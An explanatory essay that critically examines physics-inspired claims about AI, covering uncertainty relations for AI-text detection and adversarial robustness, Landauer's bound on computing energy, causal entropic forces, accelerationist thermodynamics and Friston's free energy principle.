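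Ganie assumes this relation without deriving it. The paper defines no operators for content and style, gives no value for *K*, and doesn't explain how to measure Δ*C* or Δ*S*. If Δ*C* and Δ*S* measure how much a model's output varies, the relation is false. A language model normally picks each word at random from a list of probabilities, but a user can set it to always pick the most probable word. The model then gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so neither content nor style varies, and the product is zero. Ganie also says that reducing randomness lowers the variety of both style and content, so the two fall together instead of trading off.

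The paper also likens the list of word probabilities to a quantum state, and the choice of a word to a measurement that makes the state "collapse". The same comparison would make a die a quantum system, since it has six possible results until somebody rolls it. An uncertainty relation needs two operators that don't commute, and a list of probabilities doesn't provide them.

Detection can also have an observer effect, because developers who learn of a detector sometimes retrain their models to evade it. This effect comes from people reacting to the tool, so a detector that nobody knows about doesn't change the texts.

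What remains is a real theorem about detection. Let *P_H*(*x*) be the probability that a human author writes the text *x*, and *P_AI*(*x*) the probability that a model does. The total variation distance *TV* between them is half the sum of |*P_H*(*x*) − *P_AI*(*x*)| over all texts. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. If half of the texts come from each source, the best possible detector has an error rate, called the Bayes error, of

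*E* = ½(1 − *TV*)

The formula follows from the error rate of a detector that always names the more probable source. The probability that a text *x* comes up and the detector gets it wrong is half the smaller of *P_H*(*x*) and *P_AI*(*x*). The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so adding up these probabilities over all texts gives the formula.

Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of human texts and 30% of a model's texts, and the two sets of texts are otherwise indistinguishable. The distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the lowest possible error rate is 40%. The best detector labels a text "model" whenever it contains the phrase. It mislabels 10% of the human texts and misses 70% of the model's texts, for an average error rate of 40%.

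The theorem is exact, and every conclusion that Ganie draws about the accuracy of detectors comes from it. Deleting the relation between content and style would change none of them. But the theorem rules out perfect detection whenever some text could come from either source, which is a very weak condition. For example, a person or a machine could write "Thank you for your email". Whether detection can be useful depends on the size of *TV*.

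Ganie argues that training shrinks *TV* towards zero. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, a measure of how much worse the model predicts human text than the true probabilities would. By Pinsker's inequality, *TV* is at most √(*D*/2). If *D* is 0.02, for example, *TV* is at most 0.1 and every detector is wrong at least 45% of the time.

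However, the relevant *D* is for the whole text, and it adds up from word to word. If each word contributes 0.001 on average, a sentence of 20 words has a *D* of 0.02, but an essay of 1,000 words has a *D* of 1. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the error rate is at least about 15%. A model can therefore be very close to human writing word by word and still produce essays that are fairly easy to recognise. Developers also train chatbots further to be helpful and polite, which doesn't tend to make them write like the average person.

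The same thing happens when a detector sees many texts from one source. With the phrase that appears in 10% of human texts and 30% of the model's, the best detector counts how often it occurs:

| Independent texts from the same source | Rule for saying "model" | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phrase appears | 40% |
| 10 | It appears in at least 2 | 21% |
| 100 | It appears in at least 19 | 0.5% |

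If the model used the phrase in 11% of its texts instead of 30%, the distance would be only 0.01 and a single text would be nearly useless, but about 10,000 texts would reduce the error to around 5%. Extra samples help unless the distance is exactly zero. It may therefore be impossible to judge a student from one short essay but easy to identify an account that posts thousands of comments.

The measured accuracies Ganie cites vary as much as this suggests. In one study, detectors that use stylistic features distinguished GPT-4's summaries from human-written Wikipedia entries with up to 98% accuracy, which means *TV* was at least 0.96 if the two kinds were equally common. In other work, paraphrasing reduced detectors' accuracy to near chance.

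Watermarks show most clearly that text can be made detectable without becoming less natural. A program that picks words at random can take its random numbers from a secret key. Each text then looks exactly like the model's normal output to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the numbers. This works only if the text allows enough choice of words, and paraphrasing can destroy the mark. Ganie sensibly ends by recommending watermarks and digital signatures, but a strict trade-off between detection and naturalness would count against watermarks.

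### A quantum state made from a loss

Altering a picture too slightly for people to notice can still make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples. Networks trained to resist them are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, propose that an inequality like Heisenberg's explains this trade-off. They also use it to explain hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. Other researchers have offered impossibility proofs for hallucination that are of a quite different kind.

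This is a much more serious attempt than the relation between content and style, because Zhang and colleagues define their operators and prove their inequality. They start from the network's loss *L*(*x*) for a single input *x* and a fixed label such as "cat". To keep to one dimension, let *x* be the brightness of a single pixel. They then build a quantum-style state

ψ(*x*) = *A*(*x*) · *e*^(*iαL*(*x*)), where *A*(*x*) = |*L*(*x*)|/√β

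Here β is the integral of *L*², which makes the total probability 1. The probability of an input is *A*², so inputs with a high loss have the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues want this weighting because they expect high losses near the boundaries between labels. The factor *e*^(*iαL*) is the phase, a complex number of size 1 whose angle is *α* times the loss.

The phase is there to bring in the gradient. The momentum operator, now without *ħ*, takes the slope and multiplies it by −*i*. Applied to ψ, it gives

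(*αAL*′ − *iA*′) · *e*^(*iαL*)

which contains *L*′, the slope of the loss. Adversarial attacks use this slope to find the most damaging small change. Erwin Schrödinger's sharper version of Robertson's relation then gives

(Δ*x*)² (Δ*p*)² ≥ ¼ + *α*² Cov(*x*, *L*′)²

where the covariance Cov measures how far *x* and *L*′ rise and fall together among the weighted inputs. Dividing this covariance (times *α*) by Δ*x*Δ*p* gives a correlation ρ between −1 and 1. The inequality is then equivalent to *V* ≥ ½, where *V* is Δ*x*Δ*p*√(1 − ρ²). On the interpretation that Zhang and colleagues give, a classifier with *V* close to ½ is under stress. Sharpening the boundary between labels then forces Δ*p* up and makes the network easier to attack. A *V* far above ½ means that the input constrains the network too weakly, and in a language model this is supposed to lead to hallucination.

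Δ*p* is not the spread of the gradient, however. The paper's supplement works it out as

(Δ*p*)² = *α*² Var(*L*′) + Var(*A*′/*A*)

where Var is the square of the standard deviation. Let us call *α*² Var(*L*′) the gradient term and Var(*A*′/*A*) the amplitude term. The amplitude term is there because the size of ψ varies from input to input as well as its phase. With these two terms, the whole inequality is the sum of two simpler ones:

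(Δ*x*)² · Var(*A*′/*A*) ≥ ¼

(Δ*x*)² · *α*² Var(*L*′) ≥ *α*² Cov(*x*, *L*′)²

The inequality with the ¼ is the theorem about sounds, applied to the function *A*. The inequality with the covariance holds for any two quantities, since no correlation can exceed 1. The quantum-looking constant therefore comes only from the amplitude term, and the gradient term can be as small as we like.

For example, let the loss *L*(*x*) be the bell-shaped curve *he*^(−*x*²/4), whose peak has height *h*, and let *α* be 1. The weighted inputs then have a spread Δ*x* of 1, and the other quantities are as follows.

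| Peak loss *h* | Amplitude term | Gradient term | Size of the correlation ρ | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.000009 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.088 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 8.8 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

The almost flat loss hardly responds to changes in the input, yet it is right at the bound that is supposed to indicate stress. As the loss gets steeper, *V* moves away from the bound and the correlation rises. Zhang and colleagues associate a strong correlation with being near the bound, which would follow if Δ*x* and Δ*p* stayed fixed. In this example Δ*p* changes, and the association reverses. They acknowledge in their supplement that a state can reach the bound with a correlation of zero.

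The amplitude term does carry some information about the loss. It equals the integral of *L*′² divided by the integral of *L*², so the inequality with the ¼ implies that a loss confined to a narrow range must be steep relative to its height. But the same is true of other functions confined to a narrow range, and nothing in the theorem or its proof uses the fact that *L* comes from a neural network. The integrals also run over every possible combination of pixel values, nearly all of which look like random noise. An adversarial example is a small change to a real picture, and real pictures make up a vanishingly small share of those combinations.

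Another difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues set the number *α* to 1 by convention. If an engineer measures the loss in bits, using base-2 instead of natural logarithms, the network is the same but every loss is 1.44 times as large. The gradient term then roughly doubles while the amplitude term does not change, so Δ*p*, ρ and *V* can all change. In physics, 1/*ħ* sets the scale of the phase and experiments determine its value, but nobody has an experiment that determines *α*. If we set *α* to zero, the gradient disappears from the inequality and the bound is still ½.

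### Flat losses and the edges of the pixel range

An untrained network might give each of ten labels a probability of 10%, whatever the input. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so here it is about 2.3 for every input. Because the loss is constant, ψ is constant too, and its slope and Δ*p* are both zero. If *x* runs from 0 to 1, Δ*x* is about 0.29. The product of Δ*x* and Δ*p* is therefore 0, but under the theorem it should be at least ½.

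In the paper's main text, the theorem assumes only a state with "finite second moments". The constant loss meets that condition and is a counterexample, so the theorem as worded there is false. The supplement's version also requires both spreads to be greater than zero and the boundary terms in the integration by parts to vanish. The constant loss fails both requirements, so it is not a counterexample to that version.

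Requiring both spreads to be positive would not be enough to guarantee the bound of ½. A loss that varies by 1% in a single smooth wave between 0 and 1 has a positive Δ*p*, but Δ*x*Δ*p* is only about 0.02. The bound depends on the condition at the boundary. The supplement adds that, on a bounded range, the ½ may have to be replaced by another number κ, half the size of the average commutator. This is correct, but κ is zero for the constant loss, so the bound places no restriction on the spreads in that case.

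Pixel values lie in a bounded range, so the bound of ½ requires the loss to be zero at the edges of that range. This can't happen for two labels at once, because wherever the loss for "cat" is zero, the network is certain that the input is a cat, and the loss for "dog" is infinite. Extending the range to infinity doesn't help, because for every input at least one of the two labels has a probability of 50% or less and so a loss of at least 0.69. The integral of *L*² over an infinite range is therefore infinite for at least one of the labels, and that label has no state ψ. In both cases, the proof of the bound works for at most one label per network, and the paper reports no value of κ for the others.

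The experiments also replace the integrals with averages over a finite set of pictures or prompts, as the supplement explains. The proof relies on integration by parts, which doesn't work on a finite set, so it doesn't cover those averages.

An earlier version of the idea, in Zhang and Meng's *Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Neural Network Vulnerabilities* (2024), had further problems. It used the normalised loss itself as the state, with no phase, and took the plain slope as the momentum operator, without the factor −*i*. Without that factor, the square of Δ*p* as they define it is the integral of ψψ″, which by integration by parts equals minus the integral of ψ′², a negative number. The step in their proof that takes a certain average to be non-negative fails for the same reason. With the −*i* restored, they prove the theorem about sounds, with a loss in place of a sound.

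Zhang and Meng tried to measure both spreads as networks trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. A picture from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and one from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values. Integrals over so many dimensions are impractical, so they varied one value at a time and held the others at their averages. They report that Δ*x* tended to fall as Δ*p* rose, while accuracy improved and resistance to attack declined. Their method gives only trends, not actual values, so it can't show whether any network was near the bound.

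### What the six experiments measured

All six experiments by Zhang and colleagues use a probe that is easy to calculate, rather than measuring how far a network is from the bound. The probe is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between an input and its gradient, which are two lists of numbers of the same length. It ranges from 0, when the two are at right angles, to 1, when they point in the same or opposite directions. For a randomly chosen direction, the correlation between the components of the input and the gradient equals the cosine, which links the probe to ρ. Zhang and colleagues state clearly that the probe is a proxy and estimates neither ρ nor *V*.

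The first experiment followed eight networks through training, four on CIFAR-10 and four on a larger set of pictures with 200 labels. The average cosine fell towards zero for pictures that a network labelled correctly and stayed higher for those it mislabelled. In the second experiment, a small step along the gradient typically raised the cosine and lowered accuracy, while a small enough step against it often lowered the cosine without lowering accuracy. Both results appear only as curves. The effect on accuracy is expected, because the gradient is by definition the direction in which the loss rises.

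The third experiment tried to make networks more robust. During training, a method called ConjMask replaced the pixels that contributed most to the cosine with random values, in pictures that the network found hard. The fourth added LogitReg, which keeps the network's raw scores for the labels from spreading too widely, and a further term for consistency. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. PGD and APGD-CE look for changes that raise the usual loss, and APGD-DLR uses a different loss. TRADES, an established method that trains on adversarial examples, served as a reference. For the network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the percentages of correct labels were:

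| Training | No attack | PGD | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| TRADES | 74.57 | 44.14 | 43.92 | 42.27 |
| ConjMask | 85.27 | 77.55 | 77.02 | 1.28 |
| ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64 | 62.71 | 36.92 | 43.29 |

ConjMask looks excellent until the attack uses a different loss. An attacker can choose the method, so the lowest figure in each row is the one that matters, and ConjMask's is 1.28%. This pattern often arises because training has made the gradient of the usual loss a poor guide, so attacks that follow it miss the remaining weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues instead take the pattern as evidence that their method acts on one of several routes to failure. They argue against a misleading gradient on the grounds that nothing alters the images at test time, but the trained network itself can cause the problem. The supplement mentions a final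 test with the Square attack, which uses no gradients and would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report the result.

With LogitReg, the lowest figure is a respectable 36.92%. The figure for TRADES is 42.27%, but LogitReg is 13 points more accurate on ordinary pictures and trains in about a third of the time. LogitReg did worse on the other two networks, where its lowest figures were 14.59% for ViT-Tiny (32.46% under TRADES) and 21.89% for EfficientNet-B0 (28.05% under TRADES).

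The supplement also tests training that acts on a related cosine between a network's scores and a processed version of its gradient. ResNet-18's accuracy under a simple one-step attack rose from 6.84% to 29.14%, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 92.12% to 88.35%. Two other networks' accuracy under attack rose by about 5 points.

The fifth experiment turned to hallucination. The language model deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 answered 500 mathematics problems, and five other language models judged whether each answer contained confident errors. Before the model wrote anything, Zhang and colleagues calculated four scores from the prompt alone. The measure of success was the chance that a prompt with a hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a prompt with a clean one, so that guessing gives 0.5. On answers about which all five judges agreed, the results were:

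| Score | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low cosine | 0.694 | 0.58–0.79 |
| Small gap between the two likeliest next words | 0.685 | 0.57–0.79 |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 0.532 | 0.44–0.63 |
| Poor prediction of the prompt | 0.351 | 0.25–0.46 |

The cosine carries some information. Even the worst score would have reached 0.649 with its sign reversed, although it is easier to choose the sign after seeing the data. But there is no good evidence that the cosine does better than the gap between the two most likely words, which needs no quantum formalism.

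In the sixth experiment, each of 100 problems came in five wordings, and each score was used to choose one of them. The wording with the highest cosine was among those the judges rated best for 83 problems, compared with 81, 78 and 77 for the other scores. Averaged over all 100 problems, the wording chosen by cosine also came closest to the best one, falling short by 0.433 in the judges' ratings, compared with 0.591 for the next best method. The 83 is hard to interpret because several wordings could tie for best and the paper doesn't report how often a random choice would have been among them.

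All six experiments would have produced the same results without the theorem, because the cosine is an ordinary statistic and researchers already multiplied inputs by gradients to explain what networks do. The inequality also doesn't determine which way the results should go. A high cosine is a bad sign in pictures, whereas in prompts the bad sign is a low one. The interpretation accommodates both by placing healthy networks in a middle band with unspecified limits. The cosine may still be a useful diagnostic, but to support the principle itself, researchers would have to estimate *V* and κ for a range of networks and show that those near the bound are the fragile ones.

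### Networks built as quantum systems

A neural network can obey Heisenberg's relation if someone builds it to represent a quantum system. *Quantum Mechanics and Neural Networks* (Ferko and Halverson, 2025) treats a network with random parameters as a random path *x*(*t*), the position of a particle at each time. The paper uses imaginary time, a standard device that turns quantum averages into averages over random paths, and shows that a neural network can represent any quantum-mechanical theory in this form. A network defines a quantum theory only if it meets extra conditions, above all reflection positivity, which ensures that probabilities still add up to 1 in ordinary time.

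The paths must also be too jagged to have a slope. The commutator of position and momentum depends on the average squared distance the particle moves in a short time ε, divided by ε. On a smooth path, the distance is proportional to ε, so the ratio shrinks to zero. On a jagged path, like that of a pollen grain jostled by water, the distance is proportional to √ε, so the ratio approaches a fixed positive value. Ferko and Halverson recovered Heisenberg's relation numerically for the imaginary-time version of a mass on a spring, and for several networks that take such a path as their input. In these cases the relation is about the position and momentum of the particle the network represents, and an image classifier represents no such particle.

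## Entropy, the second law and free energy

Some people cite the second law of thermodynamics to argue that intelligence has limits, and others cite it to argue that intelligence is bound to grow. The law is about entropy, but engineers also use that word for a quantity the law doesn't cover.

### Two entropies

In the nineteenth century Rudolf Clausius defined entropy through heat. When a body at temperature *T* slowly takes in a small amount of heat *Q*, its entropy rises by *Q*/*T*. *T* is measured in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero, and room temperature is about 300. Suppose 300 joules pass from a stove at 400 kelvins to a room at 300. The stove's entropy falls by 0.75 joules per kelvin and the room's rises by 1, so the total rises by 0.25. The heat doesn't flow back by itself, which would lower the total by 0.25. According to the second law, the total entropy of an isolated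 system does not fall. The entropy of one part can fall, as it does in a refrigerator, if the entropy of the rest rises by at least as much.

Ludwig Boltzmann and Willard Gibbs later explained entropy in terms of particles. A microstate is a complete description of what every particle in a body is doing. If microstate *i* has probability *p_i*, the entropy is

*S* = −*k* Σ *p_i* ln *p_i*

where *k*, Boltzmann's constant, is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon used almost the same formula for messages:

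*H* = −Σ *p_i* log₂ *p_i*

Now *p_i* is the probability of message *i*, and *H* is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and one that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. The lower the entropy, the more an engineer can compress a record of the tosses.

When the "messages" are the microstates of a body in thermal equilibrium, the two entropies differ only in their units, with *S* equal to *H* times *k* ln 2. In most uses of Shannon's formula, the probabilities describe something else, such as words. Even the random contents of a one-terabyte drive, about 8 × 10¹² bits, correspond to less than 10⁻¹⁰ joules per kelvin. Warming a gram of water by one degree adds more than a hundred million times as much entropy.

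The second law holds for *S* because of how isolated matter behaves, but no such law holds for *H*. Overwriting a random file with zeros, for example, reduces its Shannon entropy to zero. An AI system that makes data more orderly therefore does not violate the second law, although the computer it runs on obeys that law and gives off heat.

By 1956 biologists, psychologists and economists were borrowing Shannon's theory. In *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) warned that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy, do not solve all our problems". He expected many of the concepts to be useful in other fields, but only after the slow work of forming hypotheses and testing them by experiment. He pointed out that only experiments, not mathematics, can show whether people sometimes decode messages as well as an ideal decoder could.

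### Temperature and free energy

A small system that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature *T* settles into the Boltzmann distribution. The probability of a microstate with energy *E_i* is

*p_i* = *e*^(−*E_i*/*kT*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A state whose energy is higher by *kT* is 37% as probable, and one whose energy is higher by 10*kT* is about 22,000 times less probable. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities.

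Language models use the same formula. The model gives each possible next word a score, which takes the place of −*E_i*, and the program divides the scores by a number called the temperature. Setting it close to zero makes the model pick the most probable word nearly every time. The equation holds exactly, because programmers wrote it in, but this temperature is unrelated to how hot the chip is.

Free energy combines energy and entropy. If *U* is a system's average energy, its free energy is

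*F* = *U* − *TS*

At a constant temperature, the most work anyone can get from a change in the system is the amount by which *F* falls. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the lowest *F*. To see this, take any other distribution *q* over the same microstates. The formula for *p_i* gives *E_i* = −*kT* ln *p_i* − *kT* ln *Z*, and putting this into *F* gives

*F*(*q*) = −*kT* ln *Z* + *kT* · *D*(*q*‖*p*)

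where *D*(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q_i* ln(*q_i*/*p_i*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which came up in connection with AI-written text. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. To erase a bit is to put a memory into a standard state, say 0, whatever it held before. If 0 and 1 were equally likely, the memory goes from two possible states to one, and its entropy changes by −*k* ln 2, as *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) explains. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so on average they receive heat of at least

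*Q* = *kT* ln 2

At room temperature, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) notes that the argument uses Shannon's entropy. The second law applies here because the probabilities describe physical states of the memory. If the bit was 90% likely to be 0 before erasure, the minimum is 0.47 times as large.

The first experimental test of Landauer's bound came in March 2012. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe how they made a one-bit memory from a single glass bead in water, about two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A laser gave the bead two places to rest, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between them, pushed the bead to the chosen side and raised the barrier again. Slower cycles gave off less heat, and the average heat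 levelled off at the bound. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a similar result for tiny magnets, which are closer to a practical memory.

This result applies to every computer that erases bits, whether it runs a spreadsheet or a language model. But a computer doesn't have to erase a bit at every step. An AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A gate that turns *a* and *b* into *a* and "*a* differs from *b*" loses no information, since applying it twice restores the inputs. A computer made of reversible gates can work out an answer, copy it into blank memory, and then run backwards to undo its intermediate results instead of erasing them. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that only erasure has to dissipate energy, according to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics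 of Computation* (2025).

Some critics argue that every operation on data, reversible or not, must dissipate at least *kT* ln 2. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that counts against this claim. When researchers moved charge across a resistor without erasing known information, the energy lost could be much less than *kT* ln 2. Reversible computers would need extra memory and have to run slowly to save energy, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

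Ordinary chips are nowhere near the bound. By Nvidia's published figures, its B200 chip, announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase about 150 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If each operation has to discard about 32 bits of input, the slack is a factor of about 5 million. If we also count the intermediate results inside the circuits, perhaps 3,000 bits, it is about 50,000. (*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* puts modern computers a billion times above the bound, so the answer depends a good deal on what one counts.)

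A factor of 50,000 is almost 16 doublings of efficiency, and 5 million is about 22. With a doubling every two years, chips like this would take three or four decades to reach the bound. Engineers may well run into other obstacles first, such as leaking current or the energy needed to move data around. The bound limits only the bits erased per joule. A better algorithm may need fewer operations for the same task, and a company can buy more electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the bound can't rule out human intelligence at that power. The bound is therefore almost no help in predicting AI progress over the next few years.

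### Forces that keep options open

Other people argue that thermodynamics pushes matter towards intelligence. In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a link based on entropic forces. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its molecules have more crumpled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced present arrangements with future paths. Their causal entropic force is

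*F* = *T_c* ∇*S_c*

where *S_c* is the entropy of the paths that a system could follow over some stretch of future time, ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the system's present state, and *T_c* sets the strength. The force pushes a system towards states from which more futures are open. In their simulations, it made a cart balance a pole upright and made one disc use another as a tool.

This is a good idea about behaviour, because keeping options open helps with many goals. But the principle does not describe what matter does by itself. A real pole on an unattended cart falls over, and the second law does not hold it up. In the simulations, the pole stayed up because a computer worked out the possible futures and applied the force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the principle as an assertion about our knowledge of a system's future path, made by assuming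 maximum ignorance.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objects to the mathematics as well. Suppose time passes in small steps, and at each step the system moves by a fixed rule plus a random kick. Someone who knows the rule is uncertain only about the kicks. If the kicks have the same spread everywhere, paths from every starting point have the same entropy, so the slope of the entropy is zero and there is no force. The force can appear only if the randomness varies from place to place, for example because a wall blocks some of the steps. In continuous time, Kappen adds, the result depends on a reference distribution that Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, considers their claim about the diversity of future paths only partially true.

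### The accelerationists and Jeremy England

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, above all AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its thermodynamic argument comes from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). Beff Jezos is the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of the computing company Extropic, whom Lonsdale interviewed in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. The notes claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They describe life, intelligence and capitalism as ever better ways of doing this, and claim that people should help the process along. They cite Jeremy England for the physics.

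England derived an inequality in 2013 from earlier work on systems far from equilibrium. Let *P*(I→II) be the probability that a system in condition I is in condition II after a certain time, and *P*(II→I) the probability of the reverse. Then

Δ*S*_total / *k* ≥ ln [ *P*(I→II) / *P*(II→I) ]

where Δ*S*_total is the average entropy produced, inside the system and outside it. A change that rarely undoes itself must produce a lot of entropy. For example, if a molecule copies itself in an hour and takes four years to fall apart, the ratio is about 35,000. Its logarithm is 10.5, so each copy must produce at least 10.5*k* of entropy.

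Copying must produce at least this much entropy, but producing more entropy doesn't produce more copies. An electric heater, for example, produces a lot of entropy without copying anything.

England's later idea, dissipative adaptation, comes closer to what the accelerationists need. It concerns matter that an outside force keeps driving, such as particles in an oscillating field. The relative probability of two outcomes depends on their energies, on how easily the system can reach them, and on how much work it absorbs and gives off as heat on the way. All else being equal, outcomes reached with more dissipation are more probable. *The Top-Down Complexity* (2017) is similarly cautious in describing a result for periodically driven systems, saying that they *can* change into a form that dissipates energy more efficiently. In 2021 England and colleagues reported that swarms of small driven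 robots tended to settle where their motion was least erratic, which is a different rule from maximizing dissipation.

| England's work | What the accelerationists infer |
|---|---|
| Copying that is hard to reverse has a minimum cost in entropy | Copying that uses more free energy is "more optimal" |
| More dissipation makes an outcome more probable if other things are equal | The universe favours more dissipation overall |
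| Models of driven particles and chemical reactions | Conclusions about intelligence, markets and regulation |
| No claim about what people should want | People should speed the process up |

The second law gives the direction of a change but not its speed, so petrol can sit in a tank for months despite holding plenty of free energy. Even if nature favoured whatever produces the most entropy, that would not explain intelligence well, because human activity adds little. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and gives it off again as heat, while human civilisation uses about 20 terawatts. Painting a bright desert the size of Great Britain black would increase entropy production by roughly as much as all human industry does.

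The argument is stronger as a claim about competition. Organisms and companies need energy, cleverness can help them get it, and those that get more may multiply. But this argument rests on natural selection and economics, and thermodynamics doesn't remove its exceptions. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years without brains, and a young sea squirt breaks down most of its brain after it settles on a rock.

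Even if the accelerationists' prediction were sound, it would not give them a reason to follow what they call the "will of the universe". A reader commenting on the notes imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her body would return nutrients to the ecosystem. Some accelerationists reply that fighting the universe is pointless, but an inevitable outcome would not need a movement to support it. If people can change the outcome, they need some reason other than the prediction to want it.

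### Friston's free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes a more technical claim about brains, cells and, in some versions, everything that lasts. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, summarise it as saying that any dynamical system with a certain kind of boundary can be interpreted as performing Bayesian inference. This means that the inside of the system behaves as if it were working out the probable state of the outside from the evidence at the boundary.

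The quantity such a system is supposed to minimise is the variational free energy. Let *b* be the state of the boundary, *y* the state of the outside, and *q* a guess at the probabilities of *y*. Then

*F* = −ln *p*(*b*) + *D*(*q*(*y*)‖*p*(*y*|*b*))

where *p*(*y*|*b*) is the probability of *y* given *b*. This is the formula for *F*(*q*) above with −ln *p*(*y*, *b*) in place of the energy and *kT* set to 1. The term −ln *p*(*b*) is the "surprise", which is large when *b* is improbable.

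Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A wet pavement then has a probability of 0.26 and a surprise of 1.35. Someone who sees it and still puts the chance of rain at 20% has a variational free energy, *F*, of 1.86. Updating the estimate to 69%, as Bayes' rule prescribes, lowers *F* to 1.35. To lower it further, the person would have to change what they observe, for instance by moving to a dry street. In Friston's account, perception lowers *F* in the first way and action in the second.

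The two free energies share an equation, but, as *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out, the variational one is not a physical free energy. The second law makes a warm body's free energy fall, but it gives no reason for variational free energy to fall. Some neural networks minimise variational free energy because engineers train them to. Friston needs a separate argument, starting from the boundary, to extend the claim to systems that nobody trained.

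The boundary has to be a Markov blanket. This means that, once we know the state of the boundary, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

*p*(*x*, *y*|*b*) = *p*(*x*|*b*) · *p*(*y*|*b*)

where *x* is the state of the inside. It is tempting to think that any barrier achieves this if everything that passes between inside and outside has to go through it. But suppose a heater in the wall between two rooms warms both of them and then switches off. The wall may cool before the rooms do. Its present temperature then doesn't account for the warmth on both sides, so one room still tells us something about the other.

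Aguilera and colleagues found this effect in the simplest systems they could use, in which every influence is weak and proportional to its cause and random noise disturbs every variable. They divided the boundary into a sensory part *s* and an active part *a*. To a first approximation there is a Markov blanket. At the next level of precision, the leftover link between inside and outside is proportional to

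*c_sx* · *c_sy* + *c_ax* · *c_ay*

where *c_sx* is the strength with which *s* acts on *x*, and so on. Like the wall, *s* and *a* each affect both sides. The link disappears only if the terms happen to cancel or some of the influences are missing. If every influence has a strength of 0.1, relative to the rate at which a disturbance dies away, the leftover correlation is only about 0.005. So the blanket is nearly there when influences are weak, but living things often depend heavily on their surroundings.

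Friston's argument requires more than a Markov blanket. Part of a noisy system's motion carries it towards more probable states, and the rest circulates among equally probable ones. The version of the argument that Aguilera and colleagues tested requires that the circulating part not link the inside, the outside and the two parts of the boundary. They found that any two of these must then influence each other symmetrically, which is unusual for an organism and its environment. The argument also uses the average rate of change, over all the histories that could have led to the same boundary state, as a guide to what the system will do. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while this average points away from it.

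Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that these derivations are largely correct but denies that they are fatal. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, reply that whether Markov blankets are rare depends on which systems we expect to meet. In a large system whose parts affect only their neighbours, most of the terms that would prevent a blanket are probably zero. They leave open whether realistic systems are like this.

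Defenders have also changed the principle. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) presents a version that applies to whole paths through time and no longer assumes that the system has reached a steady state. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) acknowledges that the steady-state version covers only a narrow class of objects, and offers an algorithm that finds moving boundaries, such as that of a flame travelling along a fuse. This answers the complaint that the method can't handle flames or organisms, but finding a flame's boundary does not show that the flame infers anything. The paper also warns against relying on the algorithm for prediction.

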